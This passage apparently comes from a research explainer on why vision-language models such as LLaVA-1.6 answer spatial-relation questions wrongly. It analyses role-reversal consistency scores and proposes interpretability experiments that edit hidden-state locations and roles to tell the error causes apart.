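A model that gives a default answer gets only one answer right in each pair, so it fails every location swap and every role reversal. A model that always gives the cup's location passes the location swap when the question is about the cup, but gets both answers wrong when it is about the plate. If the model's attention is misdirected in one photograph, its answers to a role reversal still differ, but both are wrong.

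The published scores give partial evidence about why a model errs. For LLaVA-1.6 with photographs from subset A, the accuracy of 82.2% and role-reversal consistency of 70.6% imply that about 23% of role-reversal pairs had one right answer and 6% had none. When the model erred on a pair, it therefore usually gave the same answer to both questions. This fits a model that defaults to one answer, or always answers about the same object, better than one that reverses the layout. After role steering, the share with one right answer fell to about 20%, while the share with none hardly changed.

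These patterns alone are not enough to determine why a model answered wrongly, because a model that attends to the wrong region may also fall back on a default answer. For each wrong answer, researchers could therefore read from the object names both the difference between the two locations and the difference between the two roles along *d*.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Locations at the names | Roles at the names |
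|---|---|---|
| The image information is wrong or missing | wrong or weak | right |
| The model confuses target and reference | right | wrong or weak |
| The information doesn't determine the answer | right | right |

Song and colleagues patched only pairs that the models answered correctly, so they did not make this comparison. The next step would be to correct one quantity at a time, with edits no larger than the normal differences between hidden states. Correcting the locations should repair only the errors in the first row, and correcting the roles should repair only those in the second. Random edits would serve as a baseline, and researchers would also need to count the correct answers that each edit makes wrong.

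For errors in the first row, they could then direct the object names' attention to the correct objects in the image. If the correct locations then appear at the names, attention was the cause. If not, the fault probably lies in the image tokens, which would fit the finding that amplifying their position signal corrects some wrong answers. These tests should start with direct answers, because a model that has already written a false relation may repeat it even when its locations and roles are correct.
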